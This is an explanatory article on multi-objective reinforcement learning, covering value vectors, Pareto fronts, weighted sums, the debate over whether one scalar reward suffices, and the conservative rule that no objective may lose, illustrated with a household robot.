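# Agents with several value functions: multi-objective reinforcement learning and conservative action selection

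## Reward, value functions and the question at issue

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. In most versions, the reward is a single number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several numbers, one for each goal the designer cares about, so that the system can estimate separately how an action would affect each goal. The system can then be cautious by refusing an action that it expects to greatly advance one goal but set back another. Some AI safety researchers study this approach because a system that pursues one goal too strongly may do damage that a single reward doesn't measure.

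### Agents, rewards and values

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as the control program of a household robot. A *state* is a description of the agent's situation, complete enough that what happens next depends only on the state and the agent's next action. After each *action*, the agent enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number the designer has assigned to outcomes, perhaps +10 for finishing a chore and −1 for using a certain amount of battery power. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each possible action. A Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model, consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another and the rewards.

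Rewards alone are a poor guide to action, because many useful steps bring no immediate reward. The robot gets no reward for rolling to the kitchen, but it does for washing up once it is there. The agent therefore learns a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from a state if the agent keeps following its policy. Designers usually multiply a reward due in k steps by γ to the power k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. An estimate for a state and an action together is called a Q-value. The agent receives reward from outside for the step just taken, whereas value is its own forecast and can be wrong.

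The agent corrects the forecast by comparing it with a slightly later and better-informed one. In the most common method, temporal-difference (TD) learning, an agent that moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r computes a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then adds a fraction of that error, set by the learning rate α, to its old estimate V(s). Suppose the robot values the hallway at 5 and the kitchen at 8. It moves from the hallway to the kitchen and receives a reward of −1 for the battery power it used. With γ = 0.9, the hallway now looks worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. The prediction error is 1.2, and with α = 0.5 the robot raises its estimate for the hallway from 5 to 5.6. The estimates settle over many such steps.

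### Several rewards at once

A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from an ordinary one only in that the reward for each step is a list of d numbers, one for each objective. An ordinary process is the special case d = 1. The value function then also returns a list. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert call the list of an action's values on each objective a *value vector*.

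Learning with several value functions is almost the same as learning with one, since the agent applies the same update to each component. A designer might score a robot on its task, safety and privacy, in that order. The hallway has the value vector (5, −1, 0) and the kitchen (8, −2, 0). The robot moves from the hallway to the kitchen and receives the reward vector (−1, 0, −0.5), which includes a privacy penalty because its camera recorded someone on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction errors are 1.2 for the task, −0.8 for safety and −0.5 for privacy, and the hallway's new value vector is (5.6, −1.4, −0.25).

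An agent that added up the three rewards before learning would have started with a value of 4 for the hallway and ended at 3.95, which is also the sum of the new vector's components. But its error would have been only −0.1, making its forecast look nearly right, because the three sizeable errors for the separate rewards nearly cancel out when added.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described this kind of agent in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the range of human abilities. Byrnes pointed out that if the agent simply adds the components when it compares options, it behaves the same as an ordinary agent. He wanted the components so that an engineer could look up which reward gives a plan its high value, and could delete a mistaken reward from the comparison at once. In an ordinary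 agent, a change of reward takes time to affect behaviour because each value estimate depends on the estimate for the next state. In the textbook case, the correction moves back from the end of a chain of actions by one step per attempt.

Many single-reward agents update their value estimates on the assumption that they will take the best available action next. An agent with a value vector can't do this until someone supplies a rule for comparing vectors, because without one there is no best action. All components of the vector must predict the results of the same policy. If a robot's task estimate were based on going left at the next door and its privacy estimate on going right, the vector would describe a future that no action could bring about.

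Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, built small agents along these lines. In each of four simulated grid worlds, the agent received a performance reward for reaching the goal and a separate alignment reward that penalised side effects, such as a bottle left on the floor or a door left open. The agent kept a Q-value for each reward and combined them only when it selected an action, after a transformation that magnified losses. Here, the term *factored value functions* means value functions of this sort, one for each objective and kept separate until the agent chooses an action.

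### A household robot with six options

The robot serves as a running example. At some moment it has six options, and it has learned a value for each option on every objective. The figures are illustrative.

| Option | What the robot does | Task | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | Stays where it is, camera on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Mops the whole ground floor with the camera off, leaving wet patches | 10 | −1 | 2 |
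| B | Clears the toys from the stairs | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Loads the dishwasher | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Goes through every room looking for mess and hazards, sending video to an outside server | 6 | 3 | −5 |
| E | Locks the medicine cabinet and draws the blinds | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each entry is the difference in expected total future reward between an option and waiting. If the robot expects (20, −4, −2) when it waits and (24, −3, −2) when it clears the stairs, option B gets (4, 1, 0). The row for Wait is all zeros because the robot measures every option against waiting, not because waiting is harmless. Smith and colleagues also assign the value 0 to taking no action.

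A robot that adds up each row chooses A, which totals 11, over B, the next highest at 5. It accepts the wet floor because clean rooms and a dark camera outweigh it. A more cautious robot, which rejects any action with an expected loss on any objective, rules out A and D and can still choose Wait, B, C or E. Both robots have learned the same eighteen numbers and differ only in how they use them. The cautious robot cannot work from the totals alone, because D and E both total 4 but only D includes a loss.

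### Where the question comes from

Byrnes had proposed a similar cautious rule before he wrote about multi-dimensional rewards. His *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* dates from 2020, and a comment had linked to it by 14 December. It starts with the example of a human assistant, Ahmed, who is generally trying to help. When Ahmed feels torn, his employer would like him to do only what he considers clearly good in all respects, or better still, to stop and ask. Byrnes wanted a future AGI with a brain-like design to behave the same way. Such an AGI would have a model of the world and learned reward predictions attached to the parts of its thoughts.

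Such an agent has to combine the predictions for the pieces of a plan into one number before it can act, and Byrnes observed that the designer can choose how. If the agent takes the average, good pieces can make up for bad ones. If it takes the minimum, a plan appeals to it only if no piece looks bad. Byrnes called the second method *conservatism* and added that the agent would need "do nothing" as an acceptable default for when every plan has a piece that looks bad. He also called the proposal vague and very incomplete.

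Ben Smith, then at the University of Oregon's Center for Translational Neuroscience, replied in the comments that he was exploring much the same approach by another route, with agents that act only when an action is non-negative on the whole set of their objectives. In a separate comment, a reader asked why the idea should need a brain-like agent, since an ordinary RL agent with a "factored series of value functions" ought to be able to take the same approach. The commenter guessed that Byrnes had picked the brain-like design for convenience, because the learning algorithms of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, already do what the approach requires.

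Byrnes answered in April 2021 that he had made no such claim, did not know either way and had not thought about it. He wrote that RL is a large and varied field, and that it was easier to make a specific proposal for the architecture he knew than a general one for all architectures. The restriction to brain-like agents therefore reflected only what he was familiar with. Nobody in the exchange argued that the rule would fail elsewhere or showed that it would work.

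He then put a question of his own: what did the commenter mean by a factored series of value functions? If it was the scheme in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, that might be possible, but Byrnes had had something else in mind when he wrote about conservatism. The two proposals are easy to run together, since that later essay also suggests, in passing, that an agent might act only when every component of its reward endorses the action. (At the time Byrnes believed that the brain has no such separate components. By August 2021 he had changed his mind.)

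### Three meanings of "several value functions"

His question matters because the phrase can describe three different arrangements, and a veto does a different job in each.

An agent may have one value function per objective, as the household robot does. The robot learns its safety and privacy estimates from different rewards, so the 3 and the −5 in row D can both be right. More experience will make each estimate more accurate without bringing the two closer together. They conflict because the option itself makes the house safer but reduces the family's privacy. A veto here is a decision about which trade-offs the robot may make.

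An agent may also hold several estimates of the same objective. Suppose the designer trains five networks on the safety reward alone, from different random starting points, and for option A they return −1, 0, −3, 1 and −2. Their average is the −1 in the table. At most one of the five figures is correct, and the spread between them is a rough measure of how little the robot knows about wet floors. With enough mopping experience, the five estimates should converge. A rule that rejects A because one network returned −3 protects the household against the robot's ignorance, and would do so even if safety were the robot's only goal. Smith sketched a related design in a comment on Byrnes's essay, in which an agent has a single utility function and several weighted theories of how to translate the consequences of its actions into that utility.

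In 2020, Byrnes had in mind a separate prediction for each part of a plan. His example is putting on a sock, a thought that combines hand movements, foot movements, the way a sock stretches and the prospect of a warmer foot. The brain has stored values for these pieces because it has met them many times, but it cannot have one for the whole thought, because nobody has ever put on this sock in this place with this song in their head. Conflict arises when a plan combines a piece that predicts high reward with one that predicts very low reward. Byrnes cites the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by an act that kills one. The thought "I will save lives" carries a high prediction, and "I will directly cause a death" carries a very negative one.

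The pieces of a plan all predict the same reward, so learning should pull their predictions towards agreement. Byrnes noted in an appendix that a veto relying on their disagreement might therefore weaken as a type of plan becomes familiar. He thought his proposal would survive this but was not certain, and he labelled the appendix half-baked speculation. Separate objectives do not have this problem because their value functions predict different things, such as privacy and safety, and learning does not turn one prediction into the other.

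The three arrangements can also occur together. A robot with three objectives, five networks for each objective and plans of two parts would have thirty value estimates for a single plan. An instruction to "take the lowest" would be ambiguous unless it specified whether to compare objectives, networks or parts of the plan.

Smith's own approach uses one value function per objective. So do the agents in the *Soft maximin* paper, which cites Byrnes's proposal as an earlier suggestion of conservatism for brain-like systems. If the other commenter meant the same arrangement, the question put to Byrnes is fairly specific. A veto over objectives needs a separate forecast for each objective, a zero point to measure it from, and a harmless default for when no action passes, none of which is specific to brains. A veto over the parts of a plan is harder to transfer to another design, because it can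 apply only to an agent that builds its plans from reusable pieces, each with its own prediction.

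## Value vectors, the Pareto front and whether one number would do

An agent that keeps its values separate until it acts must compare lists of numbers to choose an action. Some comparisons are easy because one list is at least as good as the other in every place. For the rest, designers usually turn each list into a single number. Critics of multi-objective learning ask why the agent shouldn't learn from that single number from the start. The answer depends on how the agent combines its values and why its designer wants them separate.

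### Dominance and the Pareto front

Take two value vectors, u and v, with one component for each objective. Vector u *dominates* v if

uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every objective i, and uⱼ > vⱼ for at least one objective j.

If each of two value vectors is higher than the other on at least one objective, neither dominates, and *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) calls the two options incomparable. The *Pareto front* is the set of value vectors that no available option dominates.

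For the household robot, clearing the stairs (B) has the vector (4, 1, 0) and loading the dishwasher (C) has (3, 0, 0). B is better for the task and for safety and no worse for privacy, so it dominates C. B, C and E all dominate waiting. No option dominates A, which has the highest task value, or D, which has the highest safety value. E is not dominated because A and B are less safe and D is much worse for privacy. B is not dominated because only A and D get more of the task done, and A is less safe while D is worse for privacy. The front therefore contains A, B, D and E.

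Dominance depends on how options compare with one another, not on whether they cause losses. The Pareto front therefore includes A and D, which each involve a loss, and excludes C and Wait, which harm nothing. The front also depends on which options are available. If someone locks the stair gate so that the robot can't reach the toys, C joins the front, because each of the other options is now worse than C on some objective.

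The front does not depend on units, however. If the designer counted privacy in tenths of a point, every privacy figure would be ten times as large, but comparisons between privacy figures would come out the same. The ranking by total would change: B now beats E by 5 to 4, but E would then beat B by 13 to 5.

### What a weighted sum can reach

To choose among undominated options, an agent needs a further rule. *Scalarisation* means applying a function S that turns a value vector into one number. The most common choice is a weighted sum:

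S(v) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weights are at least zero and add up to 1, and their ratios act as exchange rates. With a weight of 0.6 on safety and 0.2 on the task, the robot would give up any amount of task value below three points to gain one point of safety.

If every weight is above zero, the option with the highest weighted sum is always on the front, because any option that dominated it would have a higher sum. But some options on the front don't have the highest sum under any weights. Suppose the robot can clean with its camera at full resolution, at low resolution or off, and that only the task and privacy matter.

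| Camera | Value (task, privacy) | Sum with weights 0.8, 0.2 | Sum with weights 0.5, 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.2, 0.8 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full resolution | (10, 0) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Low resolution | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Off | (0, 10) | 2 | 5 | 8 |

None of the three settings dominates another. Low resolution scores 4 whatever the weights are, and one of the extremes always scores at least 5, so a robot that maximises a weighted sum never uses low resolution. On a graph of task value against privacy, low resolution lies below the straight line that joins the two extremes. If it were worth (6, 6), it would lie above the line, and any task weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

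Option B in the six-option example has the same problem. It scores at least as well as A only if the safety weight is at least three times the task weight plus the privacy weight, and at least as well as E only if the safety weight is at most three times the task weight minus the privacy weight. Both conditions hold only if the privacy weight is zero and the safety weight is three times the task weight, and then D beats B by 3.75 to 1.75. So no choice of weights would make the robot clear the toys from the stairs, although that option carries no loss and no other option on the list dominates it.

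Van Moffaert and Nowé saw the effect in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which an agent steers a submarine towards one of ten treasures. The agent has two objectives, to save time and to collect treasure, and the more valuable treasures are further away. All ten treasures are on the Pareto front, but the front curves inward between its ends. The researchers trained agents with ten evenly spaced pairs of weights. After about 200 rounds of training, the agents went to only two of the ten treasures: the nearest, worth 1 and one time step away, and the furthest, worth 124 and 19 steps away.

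Dents matter less if the agent may choose between policies at random. An agent that follows one policy with probability p and another with probability 1 − p has an expected value vector on the straight line between theirs. If it can mix policies freely, the achievable vectors form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every undominated point of a convex set has the highest weighted sum under some set of weights. A point in a dent is no longer on the front, because a mixture of its neighbours dominates it. If the robot runs the camera at full resolution on half of all evenings and turns it off on the other half, it averages (5, 5), which is better on both counts than (4, 4). If it mops (A) with probability one third and locks the medicine cabinet (E) with probability two thirds, it expects (4, 1, 1⅓), which matches B on the task and safety and beats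 it on privacy.

Weighted sums can therefore reach everything worth reaching if the household cares only about long-run averages, but it may also care about individual outcomes. Van Moffaert and Nowé give the example of two treatments, one more effective and the other with milder side effects. A clinic that assigns them at random may do well on average, yet the result may be unacceptable for each individual patient. Similarly, the lottery that displaces B leaves a wet floor one time in three, while clearing the stairs never does.

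Maximizing a weighted sum may also permit a compromise without requiring it. With equal weights, full resolution, no camera and every lottery between them all score 5. If the family wants the even split, a robot that breaks ties arbitrarily may still film them at full resolution every evening.

### Utility of the average or average of the utilities

The result in the patient example depends on when the agent applies S. The agent can apply S to the expected value vector, which gives the scalarised expected return (SER), or it can apply S to each possible outcome and then take the expectation, which gives the expected scalarised return (ESR).

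Suppose an option gives an agent either (6, −2) or (−2, 6) on two objectives, with equal probability. Its expected vector is (2, 2). Under maximin, which judges a vector by its lowest component, the option is worth 2 if the agent averages the outcomes before applying the rule. If the agent applies the rule to each outcome first, the option is worth −2, because both outcomes contain a −2. The agent would therefore prefer the option to a sure (1, 1) only if it averages first.

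The two methods agree when S is a weighted sum, because the average of the sums equals the sum of the averages. In this example, the unweighted sum is 4 either way. The methods can differ only when S is non-linear, as it is for any rule that gives a loss more weight than an equal gain.

For a household robot, averaging first suits goals that build up over many repetitions, such as energy use over a year, while judging each outcome suits goals where good evenings don't make up for a bad one. The robot's table of six options lists expected values, so a row for the coin would be (2, 2). A rule that rejects only options with negative entries would accept the coin, even though it guarantees a loss on one objective or the other.

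Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that an agent can aim only at the expected scalarised return if its designer combines the objectives into a single reward. The agent never receives the separate components, so it can't average each one before combining them. An agent that learns from the reward vector can aim at either the expected scalarised return or the scalarised expected return.

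### Why past reward can matter

A second complication of non-linear rules is that the best next action may depend on what the agent has already collected. Suppose the household scores each day by the lower of its task and privacy totals. Late in the afternoon, the robot is in the hall and can either tidy up, for 2 more task points, or draw the blinds, for 2 more privacy points. If the totals so far are (3, 0), tidying leads to (5, 0) and a score of 0, while drawing the blinds leads to (3, 2) and a score of 2. If they are (0, 3), tidying is better. The hall, the available actions and their effects are the same in both cases, and only the totals so far differ.

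A weighted sum avoids the problem because it splits into a part for past reward and a part for future reward, and the past part is the same for both options. The lower of two totals doesn't split this way. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the split because it assumes that the best continuation from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with only one objective. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. Its designer scores it by the average total minus a penalty for the total's variance. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the agent does best to choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. This requires a policy whose choice can depend on the first reward.

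The usual remedy is to add the running totals to the state, so that "in the hall with (3, 0)" and "in the hall with (0, 3)" count as different states. The agent can then learn in the normal way, but it has many more states to learn about. If there are three totals and each can take 20 values, every original state becomes 8,000 states.

Alternatively, the agent can apply its rule only to forecasts of future reward, as the household robot does, and ignore reward it has already received. This is an approximation if the family cares about the day's totals. But it may be exactly what they want from a rule against losses, since drawing the blinds all morning doesn't make it acceptable for the robot to film them in the afternoon.

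### Learning the whole front

In Van Moffaert and Nowé's Pareto Q-learning, an agent learns all the undominated policies at once, so nobody has to supply a rule for comparing their value vectors until afterwards. For each action in each state, the agent stores a set of vectors, one for each undominated way of continuing.

The difficulty lies in updating a set. In ordinary Q-learning, a new estimate replaces an old one. Here the agent has several old vectors and several new ones, and nothing shows which belongs with which. Vectors also enter and leave the front as the estimates change. Van Moffaert and Nowé solved this by storing the immediate reward and the future separately. Learning proceeds as follows:

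1. The agent starts with an empty set for every action in every state.
2. In state s it chooses an action a, sometimes at random so as to explore.
3. It observes the next state s′ and the reward vector r.
4. It pools the vectors stored for all the actions in s′, deletes every dominated one, and saves the remainder as the possible futures of a.
5. It adjusts its running average of the immediate reward for a by (r − average)/n, where n is the number of times it has tried a in s.
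6. Whenever it needs the set for a, it multiplies each saved future by the discount factor γ and adds the average immediate reward.

Once the sets of value vectors have converged, a person or a rule picks one vector from the starting state, and the agent has to find the actions that achieve it. In one of Van Moffaert and Nowé's examples, which has no discounting, the vectors at the starting state are (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6), all reached through the same first action. Someone picks (2.2, 0.4), and the first action gives an immediate reward of (0.2, 0), leaving (2.0, 0.4) to collect. In the next state, the agent takes the action whose set contains (2.0, 0.4).

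The agent must follow its chosen vector in this way because a series of undominated choices can add up to a dominated result. Suppose a robot cleans two rooms, and each option is scored as (task value, privacy). In the first room it can have (3, 0) or (0, 1), and in the second (1, 0) or (0, 3). Neither option dominates the other in either room. But a robot that takes (0, 1) and then (1, 0) ends up with (1, 1), when it could have had (3, 3). It gave up three points of task value for one of privacy in the first room, then three points of privacy for one of task value in the second.

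Van Moffaert and Nowé compared methods in Deep Sea Treasure by hypervolume, the area that a method's policies cover on a graph of the two objectives, measured from a poor reference point. Agents that used weighted sums reached 768. Agents that used a non-linear method, scoring options by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, reached 957, although this method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. Pareto Q-learning started more slowly than either but overtook both. The version that explored by picking randomly among undominated actions found all ten destinations.

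Van Moffaert and Nowé argued that their method's sets converge but gave no formal proof. They tested it only in small worlds with two or three objectives, on tasks that end. In long tasks, the number of policies that depend on the time step as well as the state can grow exponentially, and the sets grow with it.

### The case for a single objective

All this machinery invites an objection, which Byrnes once put to Smith as a question. If an agent calculates a vector of values V and then applies a function S to it, isn't it simply doing single-objective learning with the objective S(V)? Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

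1. Any rule for choosing among value vectors gives each vector a score, S(V), and takes the action with the highest score.
2. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action has one objective, namely S(V).
3. A designer can express any such objective as an ordinary reward, one number per step, whose expected total the agent maximises.
4. If the behaviour is the same, separate value functions add nothing useful.

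The main support for the claim about reward comes from some of the founders of the field. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an agent that maximises reward in a rich environment will develop perception, language, social skill and other abilities associated with intelligence, because it needs them to get the reward. Its best example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate goals, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned to balance territory against influence and attack against defence. Nobody had to set the relative weights of these goals, since each mattered as far as it helped to win.

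Clean floors, safety and privacy may look like three separate goals for a household robot only because its designer has not worked out what they are for. If the family could say which days had gone well, a robot that learned from that one signal might discover the right trade-offs, including ones that change with circumstances, whereas a designer with a separate score for each goal could only guess at them.

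Silver and colleagues also argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as risk-averse utilities. They add that a method that solves the general problem of maximising reward will also solve its special cases, including multi-objective learning.

Their hypothesis concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing a reward. They distinguish it from the older reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the four authors, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single signal. The objection depends on the older hypothesis. Vamplew and his co-authors recall that after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

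### Does every rule amount to a score for one objective?

The premise about scores is nearly right. Any complete ranking of six options can be expressed as scores, from 1 for the worst to 6 for the best. Scores can also express a rule against losses. The robot gives an option its task value as a score if the option makes no objective worse off, and a very low score otherwise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) name lexicographic ordering as an exception in *Scalar reward is not enough*, their reply to Silver and colleagues. Under this rule, any difference in safety, however small, outweighs every difference on the task. If values can vary continuously, no single number can reproduce the ordering. This exception is narrow in practice, because a computer stores only finitely many different values, and a score can reproduce any ranking of finitely many vectors. Pareto Q-learning is a more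 important exception, because the agent has no S while it learns, and the person who later picks a vector may never write one down.

In his reply to Byrnes, Smith addressed the second premise. His agents combine their values only when they choose an action, so he would not call the method single-objective learning with a complicated objective. He would accept that description for an agent that combined the objectives in its reward. He also conceded that the name was a matter of semantics.

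On its own, this reply describes the inside of the agent and doesn't settle whether the agent acts differently. With a weighted sum it acts the same, as Byrnes had observed in his earlier essay. With a non-linear S, behaviour depends on whether S is applied before or after rewards are added up over time. Suppose that S doubles losses, and that a plan loses 4 points of privacy now and restores them a moment later. An agent that learns the total first learns a privacy value of 0, so S has no loss to double. If the designer instead doubles losses in each step's reward, the agent learns −8 + 4 = −4 and avoids the plan. A designer who moved S from the choice into the reward would therefore make the agent more cautious, perhaps unintentionally, because a later gain would no longer cancel an earlier loss of the same size.

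### Which goals a single reward can express

A more careful designer might still find a reward with the right effect. Bowling and colleagues worked out when this is possible. They started from preferences over histories (an agent's possible sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

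Four of the axioms come from the classical utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. Independence requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is as good as Y. The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues introduced, sets how much a preference between two futures weakens when the same step is added before both.

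They then considered an agent that maximises one expected reward while keeping another at or above zero. This is close to a rule against losses, and it breaks two of the axioms. Suppose the household robot can choose among X, Y and Z, worth (1, 0), (5, −2) and (0, 4) on task and privacy. It prefers X to Y, because Y has a negative privacy value. A coin toss between X and Z has the expected value (0.5, 2), and a coin toss between Y and Z has (2.5, 1). Both tosses meet the condition, so the robot prefers the one with Y for its higher task value, which violates independence.

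To test continuity, let the good option be (5, 0), the middling one (1, 0) and the bad one (0, −2), and consider a lottery between the good and bad options. Any chance of the bad option, even one in a million, makes the expected privacy value negative and rules the lottery out. With no chance of the bad option, the lottery is the same as the good option and beats the middling one. So no probability makes the lottery and the middling option equally good.

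These results can count against the condition or against the axioms. Defenders of a single reward can say that the first reversal shows the goal is muddled, because the robot accepts a breach of privacy on the grounds that a coin might have landed the other way, which doesn't help anyone whose privacy is breached. That objection is reasonable, but it applies mainly to the decision to average outcomes before judging them. If the designer judges each outcome and attaches a large fixed penalty to any privacy loss, the preferences satisfy the four classical axioms, and a single reward can represent them as long as it may depend on the whole history. But a fixed penalty sets an exchange rate between privacy and the task, so a small enough risk of a breach is worth taking for a large enough gain. A designer who wants no exchange rate has to give up the continuity axiom, and Bowling and colleagues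 note that Melvin Hausner did so in 1953 to obtain utilities with several dimensions.

Skalse and Abate (2024) challenge the premise about reward most directly, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. They treat a multi-objective problem as a ranking of all policies by their expected total on each objective, and prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. A single Markovian reward therefore cannot reproduce the rankings given by lexicographic order, maximin, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, or maximising one objective subject to a threshold on another, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

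The camera settings show why no single reward can reproduce maximin. Full resolution is worth (10, 0) and no camera is worth (0, 10), so the lower value is 0 in both cases. A fair lottery between them is worth (5, 5), so maximin ranks it above both. Under any single reward, a lottery's expected value cannot exceed the values of all its outcomes. Remembering past rewards doesn't help here, because the example involves only one decision. Memory can make a single reward sufficient when the designer's utility applies to actual outcomes, but not when it applies non-linearly to averages.

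For their theorem, Skalse and Abate required the single reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. They note that if the reward only had to make one particular policy optimal, a suitable reward would always exist, provided that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They chose the stricter standard because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

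Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues showed that suitable weights make a sum respect an ethical priority. The difference between the two standards explains why this result is compatible with the theorem. Suppose safety comes first and the task second, with privacy left out. D is then the best option, with a safety value of 3. If the robot adds its task value to W times its safety value, D has the highest sum for any W above 1, and the sum puts all six options in the right order for any W above 10. Any finite set of options has a smallest nonzero difference in safety and a largest difference on the task, so a large enough W makes the safety difference outweigh the task difference.

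If an agent can choose between options at random, differences in expected safety can be arbitrarily small. A robot that chooses A with probability 0.501 and D with probability 0.499 expects 8.004 on the task and 0.996 on safety, while B gives 4 and 1. Strict priority for safety ranks B higher, but the weighted sum with W at 11 ranks the lottery higher, at 18.96 to 15, and does so for any W below 1,001. Lotteries with expected safety even closer to B's need larger weights to match strict priority, and no finite W works for all of them. A designer may well prefer the weighted sum here, since strict priority gives up about half the housework for 0.004 points of safety. For a real agent, the important question is whether training reaches D or stops among the options where the two rules disagree.

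Other goals are beyond a single reward for a different reason. A designer can specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, among other forms. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues, including Singh and Precup from the *Reward is enough* paper, showed that no Markovian reward can express some of these tasks. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists. In one of their counterexamples, the agent may take either of two actions in each of two states, as long as it takes a different action in each. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal. Here too, a richer description of the state can remove the difficulty.

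Even when a suitable weighted sum exists, the designer has to find the weights. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that small changes in the weights can have irregular effects on what an agent achieves. In their work on side effects, some single-objective agents were much slower and harder to tune to a safe policy than multi-objective ones. If the designer instead computes a non-linear score outside the agent, they often have to withhold the reward until the task ends, because a total that has passed its threshold may fall back below it. The agent then receives zero on every step except the last and learns slowly. These practical difficulties don't refute the premise.

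Vamplew and colleagues reply to Silver and colleagues that a single reward is a vector of length one, so vector methods are the general case. This is mathematically correct, but Silver and colleagues meant that a good enough maximiser of one reward would also handle several goals. That is true only for goals that one reward can express.

### What the separate numbers are for

Byrnes wants a vector because an engineer can inspect it and reweight it immediately. These reasons are consistent with the first three premises but contradict the fourth.

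In the six-option example, the robot mops the floor (A) when the weights are equal. If a toddler comes to visit and the family triples the weight on safety, A falls to 9 and looking for hazards (D) scores 10, so the robot immediately switches to D. An engineer can see from the vector that D also lowers privacy by 5 points, which can't be seen from the total of 10.

Changing the weights makes the values out of date, because each value is a forecast that assumes a certain way of behaving afterwards. The figures for D assume that the robot goes through the rooms and then carries on under the old weights, but its later choices will change under the new ones. Vamplew and colleagues favour agents that learn in advance the best policies for many possible ways of combining the values, as Pareto Q-learning does for the whole front, and can then switch between policies with little or no relearning.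 A single-reward agent that has a model of how its actions change the world can also keep that model when the reward changes, though it needs experience of the new reward before it can plan for it.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that the vector could also help people oversee an agent. The agent could explain that it took a slightly slower route because this halved the risk of hitting someone, whereas a single-reward agent could report only that its action had the highest value. An agent with a value vector could also detect an unfamiliar trade-off and hand the decision to a person or shut down. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory, which forces a choice between animal safety and production that the system has never had to make. After an incident, the people in charge could decide whether to change the weights, retrain an inaccurate value function or add an objective that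 nobody had thought of.

Vamplew and colleagues also object to an illustration in *Reward is enough*, in which an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects and ends up inventing technologies and founding a corporation. Silver and colleagues use it to show how intelligence might grow from a simple reward. It reminds Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips consumes everything within reach. The danger they describe is real, but it comes from leaving things out of the reward, and a designer who forgets about privacy will leave it out of a vector as easily as a sum.

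A reward maximiser might also develop internal goals, just as evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced animals with separate drives such as hunger and thirst. Vamplew and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that the agent would still need a way to decide between those goals. They add that designers who can specify the components directly have little reason to wait for the agent to develop them.

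Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede that multi-objective learning generally takes more computation than learning from one reward, and that the difference grows with the number of objectives. The algorithms are also less mature, particularly for deep networks with complex inputs. They estimated that less than 1% of reinforcement learning research at the time dealt with several objectives.

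## The rule that no objective may lose

A family that won't give up any privacy for clean floors can tell its robot to take no action that it expects to set back any goal. Smith described this rule in his reply to Byrnes's essay on conservatism. The rule needs no exchange rates between losses and gains, and anyone who can see the robot's value vectors can check whether the robot obeyed it, but it can rule out almost every action.

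### What the rule allows

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward on objective i that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. Let a₀ be the default action, which for the household robot is waiting. The value of a relative to the default is

vᵢ(a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)

and the *non-negativity rule* lets the agent take a only if

vᵢ(a) ≥ 0 for every objective i.

Since vᵢ(a) is at least zero exactly when Qᵢ(s, a) is at least Qᵢ(s, a₀), the agent may take an action if and only if it is at least as good as the default on every objective. The default is always allowed because its relative values are all zero.

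The robot has to subtract a baseline from its forecasts before applying the rule. Its raw forecasts are (20, −4, −2) for waiting and (24, −3, −2) for clearing the stairs, and the rule would reject both because each contains negative values. With waiting as the baseline, clearing the stairs is worth (4, 1, 0) and passes. Waiting may not be the right baseline, though, and a different one can change which actions pass. The choice of units doesn't affect the result, because rescaling a value doesn't change its sign.

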